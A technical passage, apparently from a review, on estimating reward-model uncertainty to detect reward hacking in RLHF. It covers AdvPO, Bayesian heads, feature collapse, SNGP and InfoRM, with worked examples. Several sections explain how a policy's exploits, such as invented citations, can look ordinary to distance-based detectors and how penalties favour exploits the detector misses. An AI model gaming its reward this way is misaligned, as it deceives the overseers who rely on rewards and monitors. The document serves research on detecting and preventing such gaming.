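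Miao and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a reference vector from the features. When that vector is the mean of the reference set, the uncertainty becomes proportional to the Mahalanobis distance. They use the covariance of the starting policy's responses, not of the preference data. This also assumes that the head's weights are accurate in the directions where the starting policy's responses vary. The assumption is reasonable when the preference comparisons include that policy's responses, and less so when the compared responses come from elsewhere.

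### Learning the head from differences

Annotators compare two responses, so the preference data tell the head only about the differences between them. The Bayesian linear head, one of the methods in *RewardUQ*, takes this into account. It starts with a normal distribution over the head's weights, with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$, and updates it on the comparisons. For a pair with feature difference $u_i = e(x_i,y_c) - e(x_i,y_r)$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\phi^\top u_i)$. Adding up the second derivatives gives

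$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, u_i u_i^\top, \qquad w_i = \sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)$$

where $m_i$ is the difference between the two scores. The updated distribution of the weights is approximately normal, centered on the learned weights, with covariance $H^{-1}$. The standard deviation of the reward of a response is then

$$\sqrt{e^\top H^{-1} e}$$

The formula resembles AdvPO's, with $H$ in place of $M$. A pair with equal scores has $w_i = 0.25$ and a pair whose scores differ by 3 points has $w_i = 0.045$, so closely matched pairs provide more information. *RewardUQ* omits $w_i$ to save computation, so it counts all pairs equally.

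Zhu and colleagues show the effect of using differences with two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so without $\lambda$ the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first feature cancels, so the comparison provides no information about its weight. The uncertainty of the first response is 10 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 100 with $\lambda = 0.0001$, and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. If we subtract the second response's features, $(1,0)$, the uncertainty is at most 1 for any $\lambda$.

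This example shows a weakness in AdvPO's matrix, which adds up whole embeddings. If the preference data contain the pair $N$ times, the entry of $M$ for the first feature is $2N$. The formula then assigns that feature's weight a low uncertainty, although no comparison depended on it. No fixed $b$ can bound an error in this weight as $N$ grows. Zhu and colleagues prove their version of the bound for the matrix of differences, which does not have this problem.

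In policy training, however, an error in a shared feature is often harmless. If every response to a prompt has the same value on that feature, the error shifts all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged.

### Does taking differences remove the topic?

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so using differences between their embeddings can remove the topic, but only if we use differences for both the matrix and the new response. Suppose one feature represents topic and another represents detail. In each of 1,000 training pairs, both responses have the same topic value, 1 or −1, and their detail values are 0.5 and −0.5. With $\lambda = 1$ and $w_i = 1$, the matrix's diagonal entries for topic and detail are 2,001 and 501 if we build it from whole embeddings, and 1 and 1,001 if we build it from differences.

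A new response has a detail value of 1 and a topic value of either 1, which is familiar, or 8, which is unfamiliar. The last row shows the new response minus a second response, which answers the same prompt and has a detail value of 0.

| Matrix | New response | Distance, familiar topic | Distance, unfamiliar topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole embeddings | Whole embedding | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Differences | Whole embedding | 1.00 | 8.00 |
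| Differences | Difference | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Using differences only in the matrix, as the Bayesian linear head does, makes the topic dominate the distance, which is the opposite of the intended effect. This happens because the comparisons contained no information about the topic's weight. In this example, using differences in the measured vector as well removes the topic completely.

Ono and colleagues describe a version that uses both. Many training methods sample several responses to each prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. The result is called the advantage, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. If $\bar e$ is the group's average embedding, the advantage $A_j$ of response $j$ has a standard deviation of

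$$s_j = \sqrt{(e_j-\bar e)^\top H^{-1}(e_j-\bar e)}$$

The probability that the advantage $A_j$ has the wrong sign is $\Phi(-|A_j|/s_j)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an advantage of 1, this probability is 2.3% if $s_j$ is 0.5 and 31% if $s_j$ is 2.

In a real network, the topic may add the same vector to every response and also change how the network represents the difference between a good answer and a bad one. Suppose a separate feature represents detail in answers about chemistry, and 10 of the 1,000 pairs are about chemistry. A unit difference in this feature then has a distance of $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$, about ten times that of a unit difference in ordinary detail. The distance therefore keeps the part of the topic's novelty that affects the choice between answers. To measure how much information about the topic remains in a particular reward model, a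 developer could train a probe to predict the topic from $e_c - e_r$.

Discarding the rest may do little harm, since the reward model LeVine and colleagues tested lost much less accuracy on translated prompts than on translated responses.

Differences within a group also remove anything the policy has added to all of its responses. If every response opens with the same flattery, it cancels out of $e_j - \bar e$, so the distance can't detect it. Subtracting a fixed reference response to the same prompt, such as one from the starting policy, removes the shared topic but keeps the flattery.

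### How AdvPO uses the bound

The simplest way to use the bound is to subtract each response's uncertainty from its reward. Zhu and colleagues give theoretical support for this kind of caution. They construct a choice among four actions in which picking the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are available. If a policy instead maximises the lowest plausible reward, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

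Zhang and colleagues consider a separate penalty on every response too pessimistic. AdvPO instead looks for the one set of plausible head weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. It also compares the policy with reference responses to the same prompts, which can be good human answers or responses from the starting policy. Let $g$ be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the reference responses. Apart from the usual KL penalty, AdvPO maximises

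$$\hat\phi^\top g - b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

Because $g$ averages before measuring the distance, deviations in opposite directions cancel. In the example with $M$ entries of 1,000 and 10, suppose half of the policy's responses move one step up the rare feature and half move one step down, while the reference responses stay at zero. Penalizing each response separately gives an average penalty of $0.32b$, while AdvPO's penalty is zero.

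The same averaging can keep the penalty on an exploit small until the exploit becomes common. Suppose two features are rare, each with an entry of 10. The whole policy has drifted one step along the first, and one response in 1,000 contains an exploit ten steps along the second. A separate penalty for each response would penalize the exploit by about $3.2b$ for its position on the second feature. AdvPO penalizes it by only about $0.03b$, because the average has hardly moved along that feature. AdvPO's penalty rises to about $3.1b$ once half of the responses contain the exploit.

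Ono and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that use one worst case for all responses. They prove that, in a simplified version, the correction pushes the policy in a single direction regardless of which responses have reliable rewards. They also point out that AdvPO needs the reward model's training data, which is often unavailable when the reward model comes from another developer.

The theory provides little help in choosing $b$. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, it grows roughly in proportion to

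$$\sqrt d\,\big(2 + e^{-s} + e^{s}\big)$$

where $s$ is the largest possible size of a score. For 4,096 features and scores of up to 3, this is about 1,400. Zhang and colleagues tune $b^2$ over the values 1, 5, 10 and 15, so their $b$ is never above 3.9. The distance then serves to compare the uncertainty of responses, and the guarantee on the size of the error no longer applies.

### The test with a gold reward model

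*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the published version of the AdvPO paper by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, tests whether the uncertainty rises as a policy exploits its reward model. The experiments used Anthropic HH, a set of dialogues in which annotators chose the more helpful or harmless response, and TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 13 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the researchers flipped 30% of the labels at random. The proxy reward model and the policy each had 7 billion parameters. All three models came from the first LLaMA generation, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

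They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and set the KL penalty to zero to provoke severe overoptimization. Every 10 steps, they recorded the gold score, the proxy score and the uncertainty. For comparison, they measured the disagreement within ensembles of three reward models. These are the correlations between each uncertainty estimate and the gap between proxy and gold scores:

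| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in one 7B reward model's features | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Disagreement among three 7B reward models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Disagreement among three 3B reward models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The distance matched or beat an ensemble of three models of the same size. An ensemble of smaller models, whose total size was closer to that of the single 7B model, did much worse. On TL;DR, the smaller models' disagreement tended to fall as the gap widened, and using five models did not fix this.

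Correlations near 1 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the gap tends to widen during training and any quantity that rises steadily, including the number of training steps, will correlate with it. The result shows that developers can use the distance to detect that a run is going wrong. Using it as a penalty is harder, because it must then identify the overrated responses among those the policy produces at the same point in training. The test also compared reward models only with one another, not with a general-purpose encoder.

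Zhang and colleagues also used the same features in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates uncertainty from similarity to known examples. Its uncertainty also rose with the gap between proxy and gold scores. But on TL;DR, it rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the two scores still agreed. AdvPO's distance stayed low during that period, which was one reason they preferred it. Two methods that use the same features can therefore produce different false alarms.

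### Did the penalty improve the policy?

A second experiment used reward models trained on human preferences and compared the resulting policies' responses, on 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Where it contradicted itself or declared a tie, three people decided by majority vote. For the simple penalty on each response's distance, the results in percent were:

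| Opponent | Dataset | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without an uncertainty penalty | Anthropic HH | 33.5 | 39.5 | 27.0 |
| PPO without an uncertainty penalty | TL;DR | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Penalty from three 3B reward models | Anthropic HH | 39.5 | 29.5 | 31.0 |
| Penalty from three 3B reward models | TL;DR | 64 | 8 | 26 |

The penalty won more comparisons than it lost in every test, but the evidence from Anthropic HH is weak. Against PPO on that dataset, it won 67 comparisons and lost 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results on TL;DR are more convincing, especially those against the ensemble.

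The full AdvPO method did better still. On TL;DR, it won 75% of comparisons with PPO and lost 18%. Much of this advantage seems to come from that dataset's high-quality reference responses. When Zhang and colleagues gave PPO the same reference responses, AdvPO won 55% of comparisons and lost 39%.

Ono and colleagues retested AdvPO in 2026 with other models. Their own method, SignCert-PO, also uses reward-model features but needs no preference data. It reduces a response's influence on training when the response's advantage is small compared with the Euclidean distance between its embedding and the group's average embedding. The table gives the percentage of responses that a gold model preferred to a reference answer. AlpacaFarm is a collection of general instructions, and Pythia and Qwen2.5 are families of open models.

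| Task and policy | Before training | No uncertainty penalty | Three-model ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
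| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

AdvPO more than doubled the win rate of the smallest policy compared with training without an uncertainty penalty. It made almost no difference for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on TL;DR and lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate by almost 9 points. On AlpacaFarm, training without an uncertainty penalty made both policies worse. AdvPO prevented most of this decline in the smaller policy and all of it in the larger, but hardly improved on the starting point. Some of the figures come from a single training run, and Ono and colleagues tuned every method using the gold model, which developers would not have in practice.

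## Why can a new exploit look ordinary in reward-model features?

Distance in reward-model features can flag response B, the literature review with invented citations, only if those features still represent citation accuracy. Some features may well represent it before preference training. If training weakens them, a policy can start inventing citations without changing the score or the distance.

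### How preference training loses a property

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a problem called feature collapse, where a network may map unfamiliar inputs to the same region of feature space as familiar ones. Distance in that space then fails to distinguish the unfamiliar inputs from the familiar ones.

A reward model can fail to learn citation accuracy from preference data in two ways. Every compared response may have genuine citations, so accuracy never varies. Or annotators may not check the citations, so false ones are as common in chosen responses as in rejected ones. In both cases, distinguishing true citations from false ones does not lower the training loss.

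Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a strong version of this claim for classifiers. They assume that training finds the representation $z$ of an input $x$ with label $y$ that minimises

$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Everything that $z$ retains about the input has a cost, and only what helps to predict the label earns it back. A property that is independent of the label-relevant features in the training data earns nothing, so the best $z$ contains no information about it.

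Real training does not explicitly penalize retaining information, and a reward model starts from a network that already represents a lot of it. Yang and colleagues accept that compression is usually partial. They also inferred the loss of information from how badly detectors performed, rather than measuring it directly. In one experiment, they fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained image model, on collections that each contained one kind of image, such as tissue slides. With nearest-neighbour distances, the AUROC for detecting images of a completely different kind fell from 99.6% before fine-tuning to 91.0% afterwards. For unseen classes of the same kind of image, it rose from 65.1% to 75.8%.

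Partial collapse can be enough to hide an exploit. Suppose the embedding has two features. The first is the amount of detail, $u$, and the second is

$$f = a k + n$$

where $k$ is citation accuracy, $n$ is unrelated variation and $a$ is the weight that training leaves on citation accuracy. All three variables are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference set. Mahalanobis distance would undo a plain rescaling of $f$, but it can't separate $k$ from $n$. For response B, with $u = 2$, $k = -6$ and an ordinary $n$ of 0, the distance is

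$$\sqrt{4 + \frac{36a^2}{a^2+1}}$$

| Weight on citation accuracy, $a$ | Distance of response B | Reference responses at least as far out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 1 in 400 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1 in 9 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 in 7 |

The head uses only $u$, so the score is 2 in every row, while the true quality is −4. At $a = 0.1$ the embedding still weakly encodes the fabrication, but the distance is nearly the same as if it didn't encode it at all.

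Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the loss. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a toy problem in which networks with and without collapsed features are equally accurate. Likewise, a reward model could rank every pair in a benchmark correctly even if its features no longer encoded a property that never varied there.

### The assumption that fails

AdvPO uses a confidence bound that assumes true quality is linear in the embedding, apart from a remainder of at most $c_0$. Collapse can make that remainder large.

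Response B has a true quality of −4, while a response with the same detail and style but accurate citations has a true quality of 2. If the embedding has lost all information about citation accuracy, the two responses have the same features, reward and distance. Any function of the embedding gives them the same value, so it must be wrong by at least 3 for at least one of them, and $c_0$ is at least 3. If the policy could make the citations bad enough to lower B's true quality to −18, $c_0$ would have to be at least 10.

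AdvPO leaves the constant $c_0$ out of its penalty, but $c_0$ is only an upper bound on the remainder. The actual remainder can be near zero for the honest review and large for the fabricated one, and the penalty does not account for this difference.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the mismatch worse, because the distance term shrinks while the error from the missing property stays the same. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, observed a related effect in an image classifier. They estimated uncertainty about the weights of its last layer, much as the Bayesian linear head does for a reward model. As the training set grew, this uncertainty shrank and outlier detection got worse.

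There is some evidence that collapse is milder than this argument implies. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers froze a network that had learned a misleading cue and retrained only its last layer on a small dataset without that cue. The network became much more robust, so its features must still have contained the information it needed. They also cite work in which a language model fine-tuned on noisy labels classified well once its last layer had accurate weights. These results are good reason to expect that useful properties often survive. However, those properties helped predict the labels at least partly during training, unlike a property that never separated chosen from rejected responses.

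### When the features contain no difference to find

Li and colleagues tested how much of outlier detectors' failure comes from the features themselves. In one simple case, they trained a small image network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Fur and ears are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the training task didn't require the network to learn what separates a cat from a dog.

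For larger networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, a linear classifier served as an oracle. It was trained on the features of both familiar images and outliers, with the correct answers supplied. No practical detector has that advantage, since a developer doesn't know the outliers in advance. The oracle still could not fully separate the harder outliers from familiar images. Even with features from the largest model, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on new classes that resembled the familiar ones.

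Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might find differences that a linear one misses. But if two inputs have identical features, no detector that reads only those features can tell them apart. Combining the distance with the network's confidence in its answer doesn't help in that case, because the network computes its confidence from the same features. When Li and colleagues combined the two signals, detection improved for only some outliers.

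### Useful directions that depend on the exploit

Much of the remaining error arose when the features contained the difference but also included many irrelevant features. Li and colleagues computed the principal directions of the familiar images and outliers together, kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, and chose whichever number worked best. Using only these directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. In the transformer networks, it removed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

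However, choosing these directions requires examples of the outliers, and the chosen directions did not transfer to other kinds of outliers. In one network, the 32 directions that helped most with new ImageNet-like classes significantly worsened detection of textures and of unfamiliar plants and animals. Methods that try to identify irrelevant directions from familiar data alone, including Ren and colleagues' background subtraction, gave little or no improvement in the transformer networks.

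The equivalent for a reward model would be to collect known exploits, find the directions that expose them, and measure distance only along those directions. This could work well against those exploits. But a direction that exposes padding may not expose invented citations, and discarding the other directions could hide an exploit that the full distance would have caught.

Training on examples of outliers has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". It assigned bottles and cans to that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups.

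### Familiar cues without the substance

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) examined outliers that carry a cue the classifier has learned to rely on. They trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background often matched the bird. Their difficult outliers were pictures of water or land with no bird. The easier ones, such as street numbers and indoor scenes, had neither a bird nor a familiar background.

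When 70% of the birds appeared against the matching background, FAR95 was as follows:

| Outlier score | Familiar background, no bird | No familiar background, no bird |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, computed from the classifier's outputs | 74.2 | 37.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance in its features | 69.4 | 0.8 |

Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the inputs that were unusual in every respect, but it missed more than two thirds of the empty landscapes. The classifier labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds. The textual equivalent would be a response with the headings, confident tone and citations of a good answer but no sound content.

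The misleading correlation accounts for only part of the problem. With the energy score, FAR95 on the empty landscapes was 59.9% when the background was unrelated to the bird and 74.4% when the two matched in 90% of pictures. Most of the misses therefore occurred even without the correlation, and results varied by about 12 points between training runs. The effect was clearer on the easier outliers, where average FAR95 rose from 19% to 51%. Removing misleading correlations from preference data should help, but it is unlikely to make every empty imitation detectable.

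### How a penalty selects the exploits it misses

These experiments used fixed sets of outliers, but a policy in training produces more of whatever earns a high penalised reward. If one exploit is far from the reference set and another has ordinary features, the penalty discourages the first and makes the second more rewarding by comparison.

We can calculate the effect for a policy that also pays a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under both penalties is

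$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\gamma D(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose two exploits each score 3 points more than an ordinary response. The first also has a distance 5 units greater, while the second has the same distance as an ordinary response. The starting policy produces the first in 1% of responses and the second in 0.01%. With $\beta = 0.3$, the shares become:

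| Response | Before training | Trained, $\gamma = 0$ | Trained, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Trained, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.99% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 31.0% |
| Exploit with a large distance | 1% | 98.6% | 1.6% | below 0.1% |
| Exploit with an ordinary distance | 0.01% | 1.0% | 67.9% | 69.0% |

The penalty is worth having, since it raises the share of ordinary responses from 0.4% to about 31%. But it also turns a rare exploit into the policy's usual behaviour, and doubling $\gamma$ does almost nothing to prevent this. Testing the detector on the starting policy's responses would have made it look misleadingly good, because 99% of the exploits there have a large distance. After training with $\gamma = 0.5$, the detector misses about 98% of the remaining exploits.

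As in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the policy also needs an incentive to sacrifice the missing property. Collapse creates one when something easy to produce has the same features as something valuable. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with citations, and its features no longer distinguish genuine citations from invented ones, the policy can get the reward without finding a source.

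A linear head does place one limit on hidden exploits. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a very unusual reward requires unusual features. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$D(z) \ge \frac{|r-\bar r|}{s_r}$$

If a response's reward is 100 standard deviations above the reference average, its distance must be at least 100, no matter how much the features have collapsed.

The limit is much less useful for moderate gains. In 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary response has a distance of about 64, and its reward can rise by 3 standard deviations while that distance increases only to 64.07. An exploit can therefore resemble an excellent familiar response with almost no increase in distance.

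### Training a network to preserve distances

One response is to prevent the collapse during training. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) proposes the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It changes the hidden layers so that they roughly preserve distances between inputs, and it replaces the output layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

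The change to the hidden layers relies on a common design in which each block adds a correction to its input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose the correction can change by at most $\alpha$ times as much as the input, with $\alpha < 1$. Two inputs at distance $d$ then leave the block at a distance between $(1-\alpha)d$ and $(1+\alpha)d$, because the corrections can bring them closer together by at most $\alpha d$ and push them apart by at most $\alpha d$. After $m$ blocks,

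$$(1-\alpha)^m\, d \;\le\; \text{distance between features} \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^m\, d$$

The lower limit rules out complete collapse, and the upper limit keeps the network from responding too strongly to tiny changes. Spectral normalisation controls $\alpha$ by estimating the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, then scaling the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen limit $c$.

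The guarantee is loose for a deep network. With 32 blocks and $\alpha = 0.1$, a difference between two inputs could shrink to 3% of its original size or grow 21-fold. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it could shrink by a factor of 4 billion.

The new output layer approximates a Gaussian process. It passes the hidden features $h$ through fixed random weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to obtain

$$\psi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m_r}}\,\cos(Wh+b)$$

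where $m_r$ is the number of random features and $\sigma^2$ sets their scale. The uncertainty is $\psi^\top \Sigma_\psi \psi$, in which $\Sigma_\psi$ is the inverse of a matrix that adds up the training examples' outer products, as in the Bayesian linear head. The random features approximate a similarity that fades to zero as two inputs move apart. Far from all the training data, the prediction therefore approaches zero and the uncertainty approaches its maximum.

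Both changes are necessary. In a two-dimensional example, Liu and colleagues found that a Gaussian-process layer on collapsed features stayed confident far from the data, as did an ordinary output layer on well-preserved features. On larger tasks, the combination works well by the usual measures. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, ranks it among the strongest single-model methods and reports that it detects outliers as well as an ensemble does, with little more compute than one forward pass.

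### A reward model with a distance-aware head

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied SNGP to preferences in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, takes a prompt and two responses together and predicts the difference in reward. They chose pairs because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a reward, which makes the uncertainty of a single reward hard to define.

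After training on 6,766 comparisons, the model was nearly as accurate as one with an ordinary head, scoring 87.3% against 87.7% on RewardBench and 68.0% against 68.7% on RM-Bench. It was more uncertain on both benchmarks than on data like its training set. It also made more errors on pairs where it was more uncertain. This link was modest, with Xu and colleagues reporting correlations of −0.21 and −0.23 between uncertainty and accuracy.

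They used the uncertainty to decide when to consult DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that is slower but judges better. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose to 81.9% when the most uncertain 44% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, compared with 77.1% when the same number were chosen at random and 88.1% when all pairs were sent. Policies trained with this routing also improved slightly. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, was 29.8% with uncertainty-based routing, 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no judge.

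The head therefore finds some doubtful comparisons but still scores many errors as familiar. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, accuracy was 44.9% without the judge. Routing the most uncertain 44% of all pairs to the judge raised it to 65.3%, well short of the 78.9% for the judge alone. Much of the shortfall comes from pairs where the reward model was wrong but its uncertainty was not especially high.

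It is also unclear how much the model preserves distances. Xu and colleagues apply spectral normalisation only to the linear output layer in transformer blocks, so the two-sided limit doesn't cover the whole network. Their comparison with random routing shows that the uncertainty is informative, but not that normalisation prevented a collapse. A direct test would change a property that never varied in the preference data, such as whether citations are genuine, and compare the uncertainty with and without normalisation.

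### Preserved distances include the nuisances

If distance-preserving training succeeds, it also preserves differences that don't matter. The network keeps information about citation accuracy because it keeps information about nearly everything, including rhyme. Response A, the harmless explanation in couplets, is then far from the reference set, as it was in the general-purpose encoder. Ordinary variation in many such features can also dilute the signal from an exploit.

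Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that preserving nuisances can also harm predictions. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on coloured versions. SNGP-style constraints reduced feature collapse and improved outlier detection on simple image tasks. But they made the networks less accurate on the coloured digits, probably because colour can mislead a network that has to represent it. On harder tasks, including images of tumour tissue, the constraints did not significantly improve detection. Charpentier and colleagues also made the network reconstruct its input from its features, but some properties still collapsed completely.

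Tighter constraints are not necessarily safer. Liu and colleagues consider strictly preserving distances impossible in practice and probably undesirable, because it pushes each block towards copying its input and leaves the network little freedom to learn. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that limiting how strongly features respond to inputs can cause collapse by concentrating the features around their mean. Mahalanobis distance is less affected because it cancels shrinkage that is equal in all directions, but uneven shrinkage combined with unrelated variation would still hide a property.

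The theory behind SNGP assumes a suitable measure of distance between inputs. For sentences, Liu and colleagues suggest similarity of meaning instead of the number of edited words. A suitable measure for a reward model would place an invented citation far from a genuine one and a rhymed explanation close to the same explanation in prose. Spectral normalisation cannot provide this measure, because it limits how far a layer can stretch or shrink vectors regardless of what they represent. Loosening or tightening the limit $c$ cannot make the network keep information about citation accuracy and discard information about rhyme.

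## Which features have separated hacked responses from normal ones?

Distance-preserving networks such as SNGP are designed to keep information that training would otherwise discard. Miao and colleagues instead designed InfoRM, a reward model that discards as much information as possible while still predicting preferences. When they measured distance in the features that remained, hacked responses were clearly separated from normal ones. The evidence on ordinary reward-model features is more mixed, and the evidence on general-purpose encoders is mostly indirect.

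### Compressing the features

For each response, InfoRM's language model outputs a mean $m_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$ for each of 128 or 256 features. InfoRM draws the feature values at random from normal distributions with these parameters, and a small network turns them into a reward. Ideally, training would maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the pair of responses, $S$ their features, $Y$ the preference label and $I$ mutual information. The first term favors features that predict the label. The second charges for anything else they reveal about the text. These quantities are hard to compute for long texts, so InfoRM maximises a lower bound. For one comparison it is

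$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big) - \beta\,\big[K(x,y_c)+K(x,y_r)\big], \qquad K = \tfrac12\sum_j \big(m_j^2+s_j^2-1-\ln s_j^2\big)$$

$K$ is the KL divergence between the response's feature distribution and a standard normal distribution. A feature with $m_j = 0$ and $s_j = 1$ for every response adds nothing to $K$, but it is only noise. A feature that records some property of the response with a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.82 to $K$ for each response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting that worked best, this adds 0.16 to the loss for each comparison of two responses. A reward model that gives both responses equal probability has a prediction loss of 0.69, so the property has to improve prediction substantially to be worth encoding this way.

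InfoRM's objective is almost the same as the one Yang, Kar and colleagues used to prove that features can collapse. By design, then, InfoRM creates the conditions that could hide response B, the literature review with invented citations.

However, a smaller space reduces dilution, which makes a response that is unusual in just one direction easier to detect. Miao and colleagues treat a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of normally distributed reference responses would have a larger squared Mahalanobis distance. For those reference responses, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With 128 features, the average is 128 and the 1% threshold is about 168. A response that is unusual in one direction must then be about 6.3 standard deviations out to have an even chance of crossing the threshold, compared with about 14.6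 for 4,096 features. Part of InfoRM's success may therefore come from having fewer features, regardless of what information they contain.

### Did the hacked responses lie far out?

The reference set was the starting policy's responses. Miao and colleagues trained policies from four base models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). They collected responses to prompts from fifteen datasets, which included general instructions, questions with false premises and harmful requests. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of caution, or strayed far from the question.

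In all 60 combinations of model and dataset, the hacked responses had much larger distances than the normal ones, which stayed close to the starting policy's responses. The test covered a broad range of prompts but only a narrow range of hacks, because the policies had all trained on the same two sets of Anthropic prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and GPT-4 looked for the same three faults every time.

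Response B has none of those faults, so GPT-4 would probably have labelled it normal. If it had been near the reference mean, it would have seemed to confirm that normal responses have small distances from it. The three faults change the wording or topic so much that a general-purpose encoder might also have detected them, but Miao and colleagues did not include one.

The share of responses beyond the 1% threshold is used to track hacking during training. It stayed low early in training, then rose sharply in runs that used an ordinary reward model. Stopping those runs when the share began to rise produced better policies than a KL penalty did. The share is less reliable as an estimate of how many responses are hacked. Before fitting the mean and covariance, Miao and colleagues remove extreme reference responses to make the rest look more normally distributed. This shrinks the covariance and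 lengthens every distance, so more than 1% of ordinary responses may cross the threshold. They also apply a mapping to the features that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish.

### Did penalising the distance help?

Miao and colleagues also subtracted the distance from the reward during training, and $\gamma = 0.1$ worked best. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses with those of policies trained on InfoRM with either no penalty or a KL penalty. Each cell gives the percentages of wins and losses for the distance penalty, and the rest were ties.

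| Base model | No penalty, helpfulness prompts | No penalty, harmlessness prompts | KL penalty, helpfulness prompts | KL penalty, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

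Compared with using no penalty, the distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where policies trained on InfoRM still showed some hacking. On helpfulness prompts, where Miao and colleagues found no remaining hacking, the distance penalty made little difference but the KL penalty did considerable harm. This suggests that the distance produced fewer harmful false alarms than the KL divergence, which penalises any change in the probabilities of words.

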